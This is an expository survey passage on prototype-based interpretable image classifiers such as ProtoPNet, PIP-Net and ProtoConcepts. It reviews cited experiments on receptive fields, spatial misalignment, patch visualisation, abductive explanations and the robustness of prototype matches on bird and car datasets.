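*Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2021) builds each prototype from four or nine vectors, called parts. When the network compares a prototype with the image at a grid position, an added layer uses the image's features to compute how far to shift each part. The prototype's similarity is the sum of the dot products between each part and the image features at its shifted position. The part and feature vectors all have a fixed length, so the sum is a cosine similarity, and each part of a four-part prototype can contribute at most 0.25.

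A shifted part usually lands between grid positions, where the network has to blend neighbouring latent patches. Ordinary averaging would shorten the vectors, so the network averages the squares of their numbers and takes the square root, which preserves the length. Projection then moves all the parts of a prototype onto the same training photograph, so people see one bird with four or nine boxes on it.

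On full bird photographs, the four-part version is more accurate than ProtoPNet with every backbone that Donnelly and colleagues tried, for instance 76.8% against 72.4% with ResNet-34. Movement explains little of this gain, since four-part prototypes with rigid parts scored within 0.4 points of the movable ones on all seven backbones. Most of the gain must come from the other changes, such as cosine similarity and a stricter training objective. Movement helped nine-part prototypes by 5.9 and 4.3 points with the two VGG backbones, but hardly at all with the other five.

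The explanations also become longer, since six nine-part prototypes per species make 54 patches. The shifts depend on the grid position but not on the prototype, so all prototypes at one position deform in the same way. Donnelly and colleagues call this a limitation, and they also found matched parts that did not show the same thing.

### Several patches for one prototype

Sharing prototypes between species can make a single patch harder to interpret. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows a ProtoPool explanation that matches the head of a brown thrasher with the blue head of a barn swallow. The match can hardly be based on colour, but a reader can't tell from the two patches what it is based on.

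The ProtoConcepts design shows several training patches per prototype so that people can look for what the patches have in common. Each prototype is a ball in the feature space, and training adjusts both its centre and its radius. As in ProtoPNet, similarity rises as a latent patch gets closer to the centre, but it stays at a fixed maximum once the patch is inside the ball. All the training patches in the ball therefore have the same similarity to the prototype, and each illustrates it equally well.

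Two penalties control what the balls contain. The first helps to fill them by pulling several prototypes of the correct class towards each training image, whereas ProtoPNet's cluster cost pulls only the nearest prototype. The second keeps the radii small so that the patches in a ball stay alike. Ma and colleagues delete any empty ball, since it has no patches to show.

The method can modify several existing designs, but accuracy can depend on the starting radius. In a version of ProtoPool with 202 prototypes, a starting radius of 4.0 left only 61 with any patches, and deleting the others lowered accuracy on birds from 85.4% to 81.5%. A starting radius of 4.5 left 188 prototypes, and accuracy was 85.2%. With suitable settings, the extra patches barely reduce accuracy. A modified ProtoPNet with a VGG-19 backbone scored 77.9%, compared with 78.0% for the original.

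For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet's single patch shows the red throat, which suggests that the colour is the evidence. The corresponding ProtoConcepts patches show red or grey throats, but they all show a grey head changing to a white breast. The two prototypes come from separately trained networks, so ProtoPNet's may still have depended on red, but a person can't tell from one patch.

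A later design, LucidPPN, processes colour separately from shape and texture. One branch of the network receives the photograph in greyscale and a second receives only colour information, so an explanation can show how much each contributed. LucidPPN also keeps the prototypes of every class in the same order of body parts, so that people can compare the same part, such as the belly, across classes. On Stanford Cars, colour turned out to be unimportant, as expected when the same car model comes in many colours.

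### PIP-Net turns a prototype into a channel

In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) trace unclear prototypes to the way networks learn from class labels. Their toy example is a set of cartoons in which two children are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog, and sad otherwise. A network trained only on the labels "happy" and "sad" can classify these pictures without separating suns from dogs, so a single prototype may represent both. PIP-Net therefore learns its first version of the prototypes without labels.

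It also has no stored prototype vectors and computes no distances. Each channel of the feature map is a prototype, and the network reaches its class scores in three steps:

1. At every grid position, apply a softmax across the channels, so that the numbers at that position lie between 0 and 1 and add up to one.
2. For each channel d, take the highest number anywhere on the grid. This is the presence score p_d.
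3. For each class c, compute score_c = Σ_d p_d · ω_dc, where no weight ω_dc may be negative.

The softmax makes the channel values at each position sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others. Ideally, one channel gets nearly 1 and the others nearly 0, which gives the latent patch high purity. The backbone sets the maximum number of prototypes, which is 2,048 for ResNet-50 and 768 for ConvNeXt-tiny, a newer convolutional network. Nauta and colleagues also alter the last layers to give a finer grid, with 26 by 26 or 28 by 28 positions instead of 7 by 7.

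**The alignment loss.** Softmax alone doesn't make latent patches pure, so training needs a loss that does. It starts from two altered copies of each photograph. As Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) describe in *Supplementary material for PIP-Net*, a first random change, such as a rotation or a shift, applies to both copies alike. A second one, such as a change in brightness or hue, differs between them. Apart from slight cropping, each grid position then covers the same pixels in both copies. Write z′ and z″ for the softmax outputs of the two copies:

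L_A = −(1/HW) · Σ_{h,w} log(z′[h, w] · z″[h, w])

The dot product reaches 1 only if the network assigns the position entirely to the same channel in both copies. If it splits the position evenly between the same two channels in both copies, the dot product is 0.5 and the position adds 0.69 to the sum, even though the copies agree. The loss therefore favors assigning each position to a single channel, as well as agreement between the copies. The choice of alterations also influences what the prototypes represent, because the network learns to ignore the differences they create.

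**The uniformity loss.** A network could make the alignment loss zero by assigning every position in every image to one channel. To prevent this, PIP-Net adds a loss that keeps all the channels in use, which Nauta and colleagues call the tanh-loss:

L_T = −(1/D) · Σ_d log(tanh(Σ_b p_{b,d}) + ε)

D is the number of channels, ε is a small constant, and b runs over the batch of images the network processes in one training step. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. A channel that is absent from the whole batch incurs a large penalty, but once its presence scores add up to 3, tanh is 0.995 and further appearances barely reduce the penalty. A prototype for sky can therefore appear in many photographs, while a prototype for an unusual beak can appear in only a few.

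**Training with labels.** After ten passes through the data with these two losses, the whole network, including the backbone, trains for 60 more passes with a classification loss added. At this stage the class scores go through the function log(score² + 1) before the softmax. This flattens high scores, so reducing the weights of irrelevant prototypes lowers the loss more than raising the weights of relevant ones.

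More than 99% of the weights end up at zero. In the ConvNeXt version for birds, 495 channels keep at least one weight above zero, and an explanation of the predicted species uses about four of them. Its accuracy is 84.3%, while the ResNet-50 version reaches 82.0%, about the same as ProtoTree.

Because no weight is negative, an absent prototype never counts for or against a class. An image with no relevant prototypes therefore scores near zero for every class, unlike in ProtoPNet. Nauta and colleagues tested a PIP-Net trained on 37 breeds of cats and dogs. With thresholds that accepted 95% of the pet photographs, it also accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs. Because PIP-Net takes the maximum over the grid, it detects whether a prototype is present but not how many times it appears, so it may fail where classes differ only in how often a feature occurs.

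PIP-Net has no prototype vectors, so it has no projection step. Training therefore doesn't end with a sudden change to the network, and two prototypes cannot become identical by being projected onto the same patch. To show people a prototype, Nauta and colleagues display the ten training patches with the highest scores in the prototype's channel, which gives them more information than a single patch would.

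The disadvantage is that, unlike in ProtoPNet, the displayed patches are not part of the computation and only illustrate what a channel responds to. Chen and colleagues had raised the same objection to taking prototypes from an ordinary trained network.

PIP-Net resolves half of the objection. Each channel's score enters the class score directly, so the explanation correctly shows which prototypes counted, where they appeared and how much they added. But people still have to infer what a prototype means from the ten patches. A score near 1 means that the channel outscored the others at that position, which doesn't guarantee that the image there closely resembles the patches shown. Rare prototypes have fewer than ten good matches, so weaker matches fill the remaining places. According to *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users often come across PIP-Net prototypes with no clear meaning.

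### Without projection, what makes the displayed patch the prototype?

*ProtoSolo* also omits projection and reports that this raised accuracy for both its own design and ProtoPNet. It measures how far each unprojected prototype lies from the nearest training feature, which is the one people would see.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy with projection | Accuracy without | Average distance without |
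|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds | 79.2% | 79.8% | 1.36 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 86.1% | 89.9% | 1.16 |
| ProtoSolo, birds | 74.8% | 74.9% | 0.01 |
| ProtoSolo, cars | 89.1% | 89.5% | 0.01 |

The large gain for ProtoPNet on cars is doubtful. Both of its figures with projection are identical to published results for a ResNet-34 backbone, but the ProtoSolo experiments use ResNet-50, so the backbone may explain part of the gain.

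*ProtoSolo* argues that the prototypes still remain closely tied to training images. For ProtoPNet on birds, it cites an average cosine similarity of 0.93 between each prototype and its nearest latent patch. But ProtoPNet scores patches by distance, not angle. A distance of 1.36 gives a similarity score of only 0.43, far below the 1.447 for the Brewer's sparrow prototype that fitted the clay-coloured sparrow so poorly. The network would therefore score the displayed patch as a bad match for the prototype it illustrates. ProtoSolo's distance of 0.01 gives a score of about 8.5, close to the maximum of 9.2, so its displayed patches are practically the same as its prototypes.

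Other designs fit this pattern. ProtoTree's bird prototypes finish training at an average distance of 0.002 from the nearest latent patch, and Nauta and colleagues found that projection changed accuracy by less than a hundredth of a point. Rymarczyk and colleagues measured changes of half a point or less in ProtoPool, some of them increases. Projection seems to affect accuracy little when training has already brought the prototypes close to real patches, and skipping it then does little harm to the explanation. If skipping it raises accuracy a lot, the prototypes may be far from any real patch, which would make the pictures misleading.

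A design without projection needs some other link between the picture and the prototype. ProtoConcepts builds one in by giving all the patches in a ball the same similarity. ProtoSolo relies on the distance between the picture and the prototype being small, which someone has to measure after training. In PIP-Net, the only link is that the picture scores high in the channel.

PIP-Net's prototypes are nevertheless the most promising for a classifier already in use, because every backbone has channels. However, an ordinary backbone's channels lack the purity that PIP-Net's training produces. All the designs so far train the backbone at some stage, even ProtoPShare, whose merging step leaves it unchanged.

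| Design | What a prototype is | Can classes share it? | Does training change the backbone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | The vector of one training patch | No | Yes |
| ProtoPShare | The same, after merging | Yes | Yes, before merging |
| ProtoTree | The vector of one training patch, tested at a branching point | Yes | Yes |
| ProtoPool | The vector of one training patch, from a common pool | Yes | Yes |
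| ProtoSolo | A map of one channel over the whole grid | No | Yes |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | Four or nine vectors that can shift | No | Yes |
| ProtoConcepts | A ball that contains several training patches | Depends on the design it modifies | Yes |
| LucidPPN | An object part, with separate scores for colour and for shape and texture | No | Yes |
| PIP-Net | A channel | Yes | Yes |

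## Do the patches shown account for the network's decision?

ProtoPNet's arithmetic is easy to check, but people see only a few boxes drawn on photographs. A box may not mark the pixels that produced the score. Even if every box is accurate, the patches shown may not determine the network's decision, because the many scores left out of the explanation could still favour another class.

### How many pixels can affect one latent patch?

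The receptive field of a number inside a network is the set of input pixels that can affect it. In a convolutional network, the receptive field grows with each layer. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows this with two filters. Each output of the first filter depends on a 2 by 2 block of inputs. The second combines 2 by 2 blocks of those outputs, so each of its own outputs depends on a 3 by 3 block of the original inputs.

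Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for the width of this region. It starts from one position in the final feature map, which has a width of 1, and works back towards the image. If a layer's filter is k positions wide and moves s positions at a time, then

r_in = s · r_out + (k − s)

where r_out is the width at the layer's output and r_in the width at its input. VGG-16, one of ProtoPNet's backbones, has thirteen convolutions with k = 3 and s = 1, and five pooling layers, which shrink the grid, with k = s = 2. Going backwards, each convolution therefore adds 2 to the width, and each pooling layer doubles it.

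| Layers of VGG-16, from last to first | Width after including them |
|---|---|
| Pooling and three convolutions | 8 |
| Pooling and three convolutions | 22 |
| Pooling and three convolutions | 50 |
| Pooling and two convolutions | 104 |
| Pooling and two convolutions | 212 |

In an image 224 pixels wide, a latent patch that supposedly represents a block of 32 by 32 pixels can depend on a window 212 pixels wide. The window is 483 pixels wide for ResNet-50 and 1,507 for ResNet-152, so with these two backbones every latent patch can depend on every pixel in the image.

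In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) calculated the average share of the image inside the receptive field. It was 100% for most of the backbones used in prototype networks and about 70% for VGG-19, the lowest among those in earlier work. They ask whether a box around roughly 5% of the image can fairly be called the evidence. The heat map's smooth colours add to the false precision. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) notes that any gradual change in the overlay probably comes from enlarging a 7 by 7 grid.

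But a pixel that can affect a latent patch may affect it very little. Pixels near the centre of the receptive field reach the output by more paths through the network than pixels at its edge. According to *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve, so the pixels that matter occupy only a fraction of the full receptive field. The size of the receptive field therefore shows only that the box may leave out pixels that matter. Checking whether it does requires changing pixels outside the box and measuring how much the latent patch changes.

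### Altering the photograph outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, did this for every test image in the bird dataset. Their term for a prototype's dependence on pixels outside its box is spatial misalignment. The test works as follows:

1. Find the prototype with the highest similarity score and draw its box. The box encloses the top 10% of the enlarged similarity map instead of ProtoPNet's 5%, which makes the test more lenient.
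2. Compute how each pixel outside the box affects that score, and change those pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it.
3. Repeat this for 40 steps, with a limit on the total change, and leave every pixel inside the box alone.

If all the evidence lay inside the box, the score would not move. The benchmark reports four things:

- Location change is the share of the area covered by the old and new boxes together that they do not have in common.
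- Activation change is the percentage of its score that the prototype loses.
- Rank change is the number of additional prototypes from other classes that now score higher than this one.
- Accuracy change is the difference in the network's accuracy on the original and altered photographs.

The table gives the results with a ResNet-34 backbone, averaged over three training runs. TesNet is a prototype network that scores a latent patch by projecting it onto the prototype's vector instead of measuring the distance between them. The "repaired" rows show the best version of a training method that Sacha and colleagues designed to reduce misalignment.

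| Network | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy, original → altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% → 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, repaired | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5% → 74.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% → 70.4% |
| ProtoTree, repaired | 20.7% | 1.7% | 6.2 | 82.9% → 78.0% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% → 76.0% |
| ProtoPool, repaired | 30.0% | 8.4% | 4.1 | 81.2% → 77.4% |
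| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% → 75.8% |
| TesNet, repaired | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 82.6% → 81.5% |

In ProtoPNet, changing pixels outside the box can reduce the best prototype's score by almost a quarter. That drop comes from the most damaging changes an optimiser could find, so it doesn't measure how much the surroundings affect the score in an ordinary photograph. With VGG-16, which has a narrower receptive field, the activation changes by only 7.0%.

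The percentages are hard to compare between designs because each calculates similarity differently. For example, a 10% loss on ProtoPNet's logarithmic scale is not equivalent to a 10% loss for TesNet. Rank change avoids this problem, and TesNet still does much better than ProtoPNet on it. TesNet was about as robust when Sacha and colleagues removed its special loss terms, so they suspected that the projection was responsible for its robustness.

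The accuracy figures are harder to interpret, because accuracy could fall even if every box were exact. The altered area includes other prototypes' boxes. If one prototype matches the head and another the wing, changing the wing can legitimately change the network's answer.

More recent results show that the measures can diverge widely. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) reports that InfoDisent with a vision transformer backbone has a location change of 0.37% and an activation change of 0.11%, both close to perfect, yet its accuracy drops from 83.7% to 67.2%. The paper's own design, also called ProtoQuant, compares latent patches with a learned list of reference vectors. With a transformer backbone, it loses only 0.35 points of accuracy and 0.07% of the prototype's score, but its boxes still move by 20.3%, which the paper attributes to inaccurate methods of drawing them.

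Passing the benchmark doesn't prove that the evidence is local either. ProtoViT, another transformer design, loses only 2.6 points of accuracy on it. But attention mixes information across the whole image. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) found that ProtoViT's accuracy on birds fell by 82 points when the backbone processed each explained region alone.

### Training the evidence to stay inside

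The repair combines an alignment loss with masking augmentation. For the alignment loss, the network processes each training photograph twice, the second time with everything outside one prototype's highlighted region blanked out. The loss penalises differences between that prototype's two similarity maps. Masking augmentation selects half of the training photographs at random and covers one to six rectangles in each with noise or grey.

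Masking requires almost no extra computation and accounted for much of the improvement on birds. By itself, it reduced ProtoPNet's activation change from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised accuracy on unaltered photographs from 76.4% to 78.6%. For TesNet, masking without the alignment loss was the best version overall. The alignment loss lengthens training by about 40% on average, and giving it too much weight can reduce accuracy. At the highest weight Sacha and colleagues tried, ProtoTree's accuracy fell to 72.4%, ten points below the original.

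On Stanford Cars, by contrast, masking alone left ProtoPNet's activation change almost unchanged at 28.3%, and the alignment loss was needed to reduce it to 1.3%. Accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed at 88%. The repair can therefore work with little loss of accuracy, but the right combination of masking and alignment loss depends on the network and the dataset. ProtoPool hardly improved, possibly because its scores depend on the whole grid by design.

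These repairs reduce the influence of pixels outside the patch but do not exclude them. Carmichael and colleagues exclude them in PixPNet, which takes its latent patches from an earlier layer or a shallower backbone and draws the box around the actual receptive field. On full bird photographs, a VGG-13 network cut off after its fourth pooling layer reached 75.3% accuracy with receptive fields that cover 9.7% of the image on average. A complete VGG-19 reached 80.1%, but its receptive fields cover 70.4% of the image, so they hardly isolate a part of the bird.

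Keeping the box reliably small therefore lowers accuracy by about five points with VGG backbones. The loss can be far larger with others. A ResNet-18 cut off early enough to cover 15.4% of the image reached only 57.2% accuracy. PixPNet also requires choosing the backbone for its receptive field before training, so it can't be used to explain an existing deep classifier.

Comparing these accuracies with older ones is a little unfair to PixPNet. Carmichael and colleagues found that the published code for ProtoPNet and its extensions used accuracy on the test photographs to guide training. They set aside separate photographs to guide PixPNet's training.

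### Drawing a better patch

Another option is to leave the network as it is and change how the patch is drawn. Xu-Darme and colleagues compared upsampling, which enlarges the similarity map, with two methods that trace the score back through the backbone. Both tracing methods start from the grid position with the highest similarity. SmoothGrads computes how much each pixel affects the score, averages the result over ten noisy copies of the photograph, and multiplies it by the pixel values. Prototype Relevance Propagation (PRP) divides the score among the inputs of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), an earlier version of the study, explains that tracing the score back through the backbone takes into account the network's architecture and learned weights, which upsampling ignores.

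To test the maps, Xu-Darme and colleagues blackened the pixels that each method ranked as most important, in steps of 0.1% up to 2% of the image (about 1,000 pixels). After each step, they measured how much of the similarity score remained at the same grid position. If a map is good, the score should drop quickly. They used a random map as the baseline.

| Network and photographs | Upsampling | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random |
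|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (VGG-19), cropped birds | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50), cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50), cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree (ResNet-50), full bird photographs | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree (ResNet-50), cars | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

Each figure is the average share of the score that remained for patches in test photographs, so lower is better. Upsampling is the worst of the three real methods in every row, and for ProtoTree on birds it is only slightly better than random pixels. On cropped birds the gap is small, probably because the bird fills most of the image and a badly placed patch still lands on it.

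The misplaced patches can also make a network seem biased towards background features, such as branches. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted the patches with less than 5% of their area on the bird. These made up 51.9% of ProtoTree's test patches with upsampling, but only 0.5% with PRP. For ProtoPNet with VGG-19, the figure fell only from 23.3% to 16.6%, so some of its apparent reliance on the background may be real.

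A longer version of the test gave results favorable to prototype networks. Xu-Darme and colleagues used PRP to blacken up to 10% of the pixels in the training photographs that supplied the prototypes. ProtoPNet with ResNet-50 lost over 80% of its similarity score before 2% of the pixels were blackened, while ProtoTree and ProtoPNet with VGG-19 needed about 7% for the same loss. The evidence can therefore be concentrated in a small area even when the receptive field covers the entire photograph. However, a prototype matches its own training photograph exactly, and the logarithm in ProtoPNet's similarity score is steepest at an exact match, so even a slight disturbance lowers the score sharply.

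But PRP does not reliably fix this for every backbone. Carmichael and colleagues ran the test in reverse, starting from random noise and restoring the most important pixels first until the original score returned. With a shortened ResNet-18, PRP needed 25.4% of the pixels, while upsampling needed 96.8%. With a shortened ResNet-50, PRP needed all of them and upsampling needed 97.8%.

Such a method also changes the kind of explanation people receive, because the similarity score is built into the network but the patch now comes from a post-hoc heat map. The patch is therefore open to the same doubts as other post-hoc heat maps. Upsampling is no more built in than these maps are. The 2025 review *This looks like what?* still lists inaccurate visualisation among the obstacles to interpreting prototypes.

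### How many scores does it take to fix the answer?

Even if every box is perfect, an explanation typically shows only the few prototypes with the highest scores, and the reader assumes that these are the reason for the answer. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) ask whether those prototypes guarantee the answer. An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about the latent patches, such as their similarities to certain prototypes, that guarantees the same answer whatever the remaining values are.

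Their example has two classes and five prototypes. The names are only for the reader's convenience.

| Prototype | Score in this image | Weight for emperor penguin | Weight for royal penguin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor penguin gets 47 points and the royal penguin 115. An explanation with a single patch would show the royal beak, and the reader would learn only that the beak scored 8 and that nothing else scored higher. Another image could have the same royal beak score but 6 for the emperor beak and 7 for the neck patch. If the other two scores stayed the same, the emperor penguin would win by 137 to 115.

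Adding the next-highest score, 3 for the emperor neck patch, guarantees the network's answer. All the scores not shown must now lie between 0 and 3. The worst case for the royal penguin is 3 for the emperor beak, 3 for the back and belly, and 0 for the royal crest. That gives the emperor penguin 81 points and the royal penguin 95, so the answer cannot change. The neck patch completes the guarantee, even though it is evidence for the wrong species, because it limits every remaining score to at most 3.

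Soria and colleagues apply the same procedure to trained ProtoPNets. They add scores one at a time, starting with the highest. After each addition, they test every rival class by giving the remaining prototypes the permitted values that most favour that class. They stop when the predicted class still beats every rival. The table shows the average number of scores needed.

| Dataset | Prototypes at the start of training | Scores needed, correct answers | Scores needed, wrong answers |
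|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 8.8 | none sampled |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 1,000 | 867.6 | 940.8 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| Oxford Pets | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CUB-200-2011 birds | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |

Ten patches, the usual maximum for one class, are far too few to account for the network's decisions on birds. For example, the three patches printed for the red-bellied woodpecker contribute 16.929 points, but if a reader knows only that no other prototype scored above 3.890, the ten red-cockaded woodpecker prototypes could still add up to about 39. On cars, accounting for a correct answer takes barely more than ten scores, so the usual display is nearly sufficient.

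Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations are misleading in this sense, and that the large sets weaken its claim to be interpretable. The arithmetic supports the first conclusion, but the standard is strict because the procedure lets every hidden score vary independently, including in combinations that no real photograph would produce. A smaller set might be enough for all the birds the network will ever encounter. The guarantee also starts from the latent patches, so it holds whether or not the boxes are in the right place.

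A more economical method uses geometry. If a latent patch lies close to one prototype, and that prototype lies far from another, the latent patch must be far from the other one as well. In symbols, for a latent patch z and prototypes p and q,

|d(z, p) − d(p, q)| ≤ d(z, q) ≤ d(z, p) + d(p, q)

The distances between prototypes are known after training, so each reported distance limits the values that many unreported ones can take. The algorithm adds pairs of a latent patch and a prototype until the answer is certain, then removes any that are unnecessary. On a sample of five bird photographs per class, correct answers needed an average of 671 of the 98,000 pairs, while wrong answers needed all of them. Soria and colleagues suggest that the size of the set could be used as a warning that the network is unsure, which may be more practical than reading the set.

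ProtoPNet's distance formula is partly responsible for the large sets. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extended the method to other ways of computing similarity and trained new networks for the comparison. These are the average numbers of scores needed when adding them from the highest down:

| Network | Birds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 199 |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian similarity | 95 | 257 |
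| ProtoPool | 67 | not trained successfully |
| TesNet | 58 | 295 |
| PIP-Net | 18 | 135 |

PIP-Net caps its scores and most of its weights are zero, so hidden prototypes can do little to help a rival class. A method that exploits the zero weights reduces its sets to 103 scores on flowers and 30 on pets. On birds the average is 18, compared with the roughly four prototypes in a normal PIP-Net explanation. The bird sets vary widely in size, with a standard deviation of 38.

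## Does the network's idea of similarity match a person's?

Even if every box marks the right pixels and the explanation lists enough scores to determine the answer, the reader still has to see why the network counts the two patches in a matched pair as similar. ProtoPNet computes similarity from the distance between two lists of numbers, and the formula does not refer to human vision. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) state in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet's explanations are interpretable only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when they look alike to a person.

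They argue that when people explain such judgements to each other, pointing at two things that look alike works only if the listener finds them alike for the same reasons. If the network's reasons differ from the reader's, the reader would have to interpret the latent patches directly. These patches come from an ordinary convolutional backbone and are as unreadable as those of any other classifier.

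The condition that the network and people agree about which patches are similar is too strict for this argument, because no network will agree with people about every pair, and a single counterexample breaks it. It is also too weak, because they can agree for different reasons. A person might match two birds' feet by their webbing while the network's score depends on their red colour. The important questions in practice are how often the network's idea of similarity differs from a person's, and whether a user would notice.

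### A head that matches a stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues first tested whether patches that look different to people can still get a high similarity score. They took an image of a correctly classified bird and a prototype that matched a sensible place, such as the head, then chose another place, such as the stomach. Over 40 small steps, an optimiser changed the pixels in the relevant regions to raise the prototype's similarity at the stomach and lower it at the head. No colour value could change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a difference people can't see. In their example, the head prototype ended up with a higher similarity to the stomach than it originally had to the head, and the network still classified the species correctly.

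To measure how often this works, they tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes in 200 correctly classified test photographs. They counted a photograph as a success if at least one of the five ended up with a higher similarity at the new place than at the old one. The success rate was 99.5% with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with ResNet-34.

So nearly every photograph is vulnerable, though the attempts may still fail for many prototypes. If the five attempts on a photograph were independent, a success rate of about 41% per prototype would be enough to produce the 93.0%.

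Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary classifiers have the same weakness. When they designed noise of the same size to change the predicted species instead of the match, the accuracy of both networks fell to zero. Such noise is unlikely to occur by accident because it has to be computed for a particular network and photograph, so the test matters most where someone has a reason to deceive the user. It also shows that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee any visible likeness.

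### A clue that people cannot see

In the second test, which needs no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and heavily compressed their training photographs as JPEGs, at 20% quality. JPEG compression discards detail and leaves artefacts that people barely notice. A real dataset could end up like this if photographs of different classes came from different sources.

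They then tested each network twice, once on test photographs with the same pattern of compression and once on the clean originals. The last column gives the accuracy of ProtoPNets trained without compression.

| Backbone | Compressed as in training | Clean | Trained and tested without compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 79.6% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.4% |

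On matching test photographs, the flawed networks were 2.6 to 4.7 points more accurate than the normal ones, so a routine accuracy check would have made them look better. The drop on clean photographs is more severe than the table suggests, because half the species have identical photographs in both tests and the whole loss falls on the other half. Accuracy for those species must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 points.

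For a compressed test photograph, the explanation showed part of the bird next to a similar-looking part from a training photograph, and a person would have accepted the match. But when Hoffmann and colleagues removed the compression, the prototype's similarity score dropped sharply, although the photograph looked almost the same. The scores didn't all shrink in proportion, and different prototypes often moved to the top of the list. The compression artefacts had contributed to the match, which a pair of patches cannot show.

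Heat maps would probably have done no better, because compression affects the whole photograph and, unlike the word "portable" on a chest X-ray, has no specific location to highlight. Hoffmann and colleagues consider the problem more severe for medical images than for birds. People easily spot a strange match between birds, but a user may want to learn from the network which pattern in a medical image indicates a disease. They present their results as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general.

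### What the repairs cost

Both faults have partial remedies. Hoffmann and colleagues used adversarial training to make the matches less likely to move. This method adds harmful noise to the training photographs so that the network learns to resist it.

| Backbone | Training | Accuracy on clean photographs | Photographs with a moved match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 75.8% | 99.5% |
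| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Standard | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8% | 27.0% |

This lowers accuracy by about 20 points and still leaves more than a quarter of the photographs vulnerable. Few people would accept that tradeoff for a bird classifier, particularly if nobody is likely to attack it.

The compression fault takes much less effort to fix. During training, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed each photograph with a 50% probability, whatever its species. The resulting networks were 76.3% to 77.7% accurate on clean photographs, at most 1.9 points below networks trained without compression, and only one or two points less accurate on the partly compressed test set. The similarity scores also became much steadier, though not completely steady. But this fix only works if the developer knows which artefact to expect. A difference in lighting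 or between two scanners would need its own treatment, and the developer could not tell from the explanations that it was needed.

In a separate test for such faults, Schlinge and colleagues slightly change the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of each test photograph and add mild noise, blur and JPEG compression. They then measure how far each prototype's best match moves and how much its similarity score changes. A test like this can reveal sensitivity only to the changes someone chose to include.

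### Recognising birds by car parts

ProtoPNet's projection step ensures that each prototype is exactly the vector of the patch on display. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested how much that guarantee is worth. They used ProtoViT, a prototype network with a vision transformer as its backbone, and trained it on birds. They then replaced the prototypes as follows:

1. Run photographs of cars through the trained backbone.
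2. For each bird prototype, find the car patch with the highest similarity to it.
3. Overwrite the prototype with the vector of that car patch.
4. Refit the last layer, so that its weights suit the new prototypes.

They did the same with 2,044 photographs from 13 bird species that are not in the bird dataset. The table gives the accuracy on the usual bird test set.

| Backbone | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
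|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

With the CaiT backbone, replacing every bird patch with a car patch lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, or about 90 more mistakes on the test set. Car patches work as well as patches from unfamiliar birds, perhaps partly because Stanford Cars has many more photographs to choose from. Accuracy falls the most, by 6.7 points, with DeiT-Tiny, the smallest network.

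Some of the substitutions make some visual sense. One prototype links black wings to black car doors, and another links orange parts of birds to orange parts of cars. Others, such as matching a bird's belly to a headlight, are harder to accept. In one correct classification of a least auklet, a small seabird, the strongest evidence is a match between the bird's eye and a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4.

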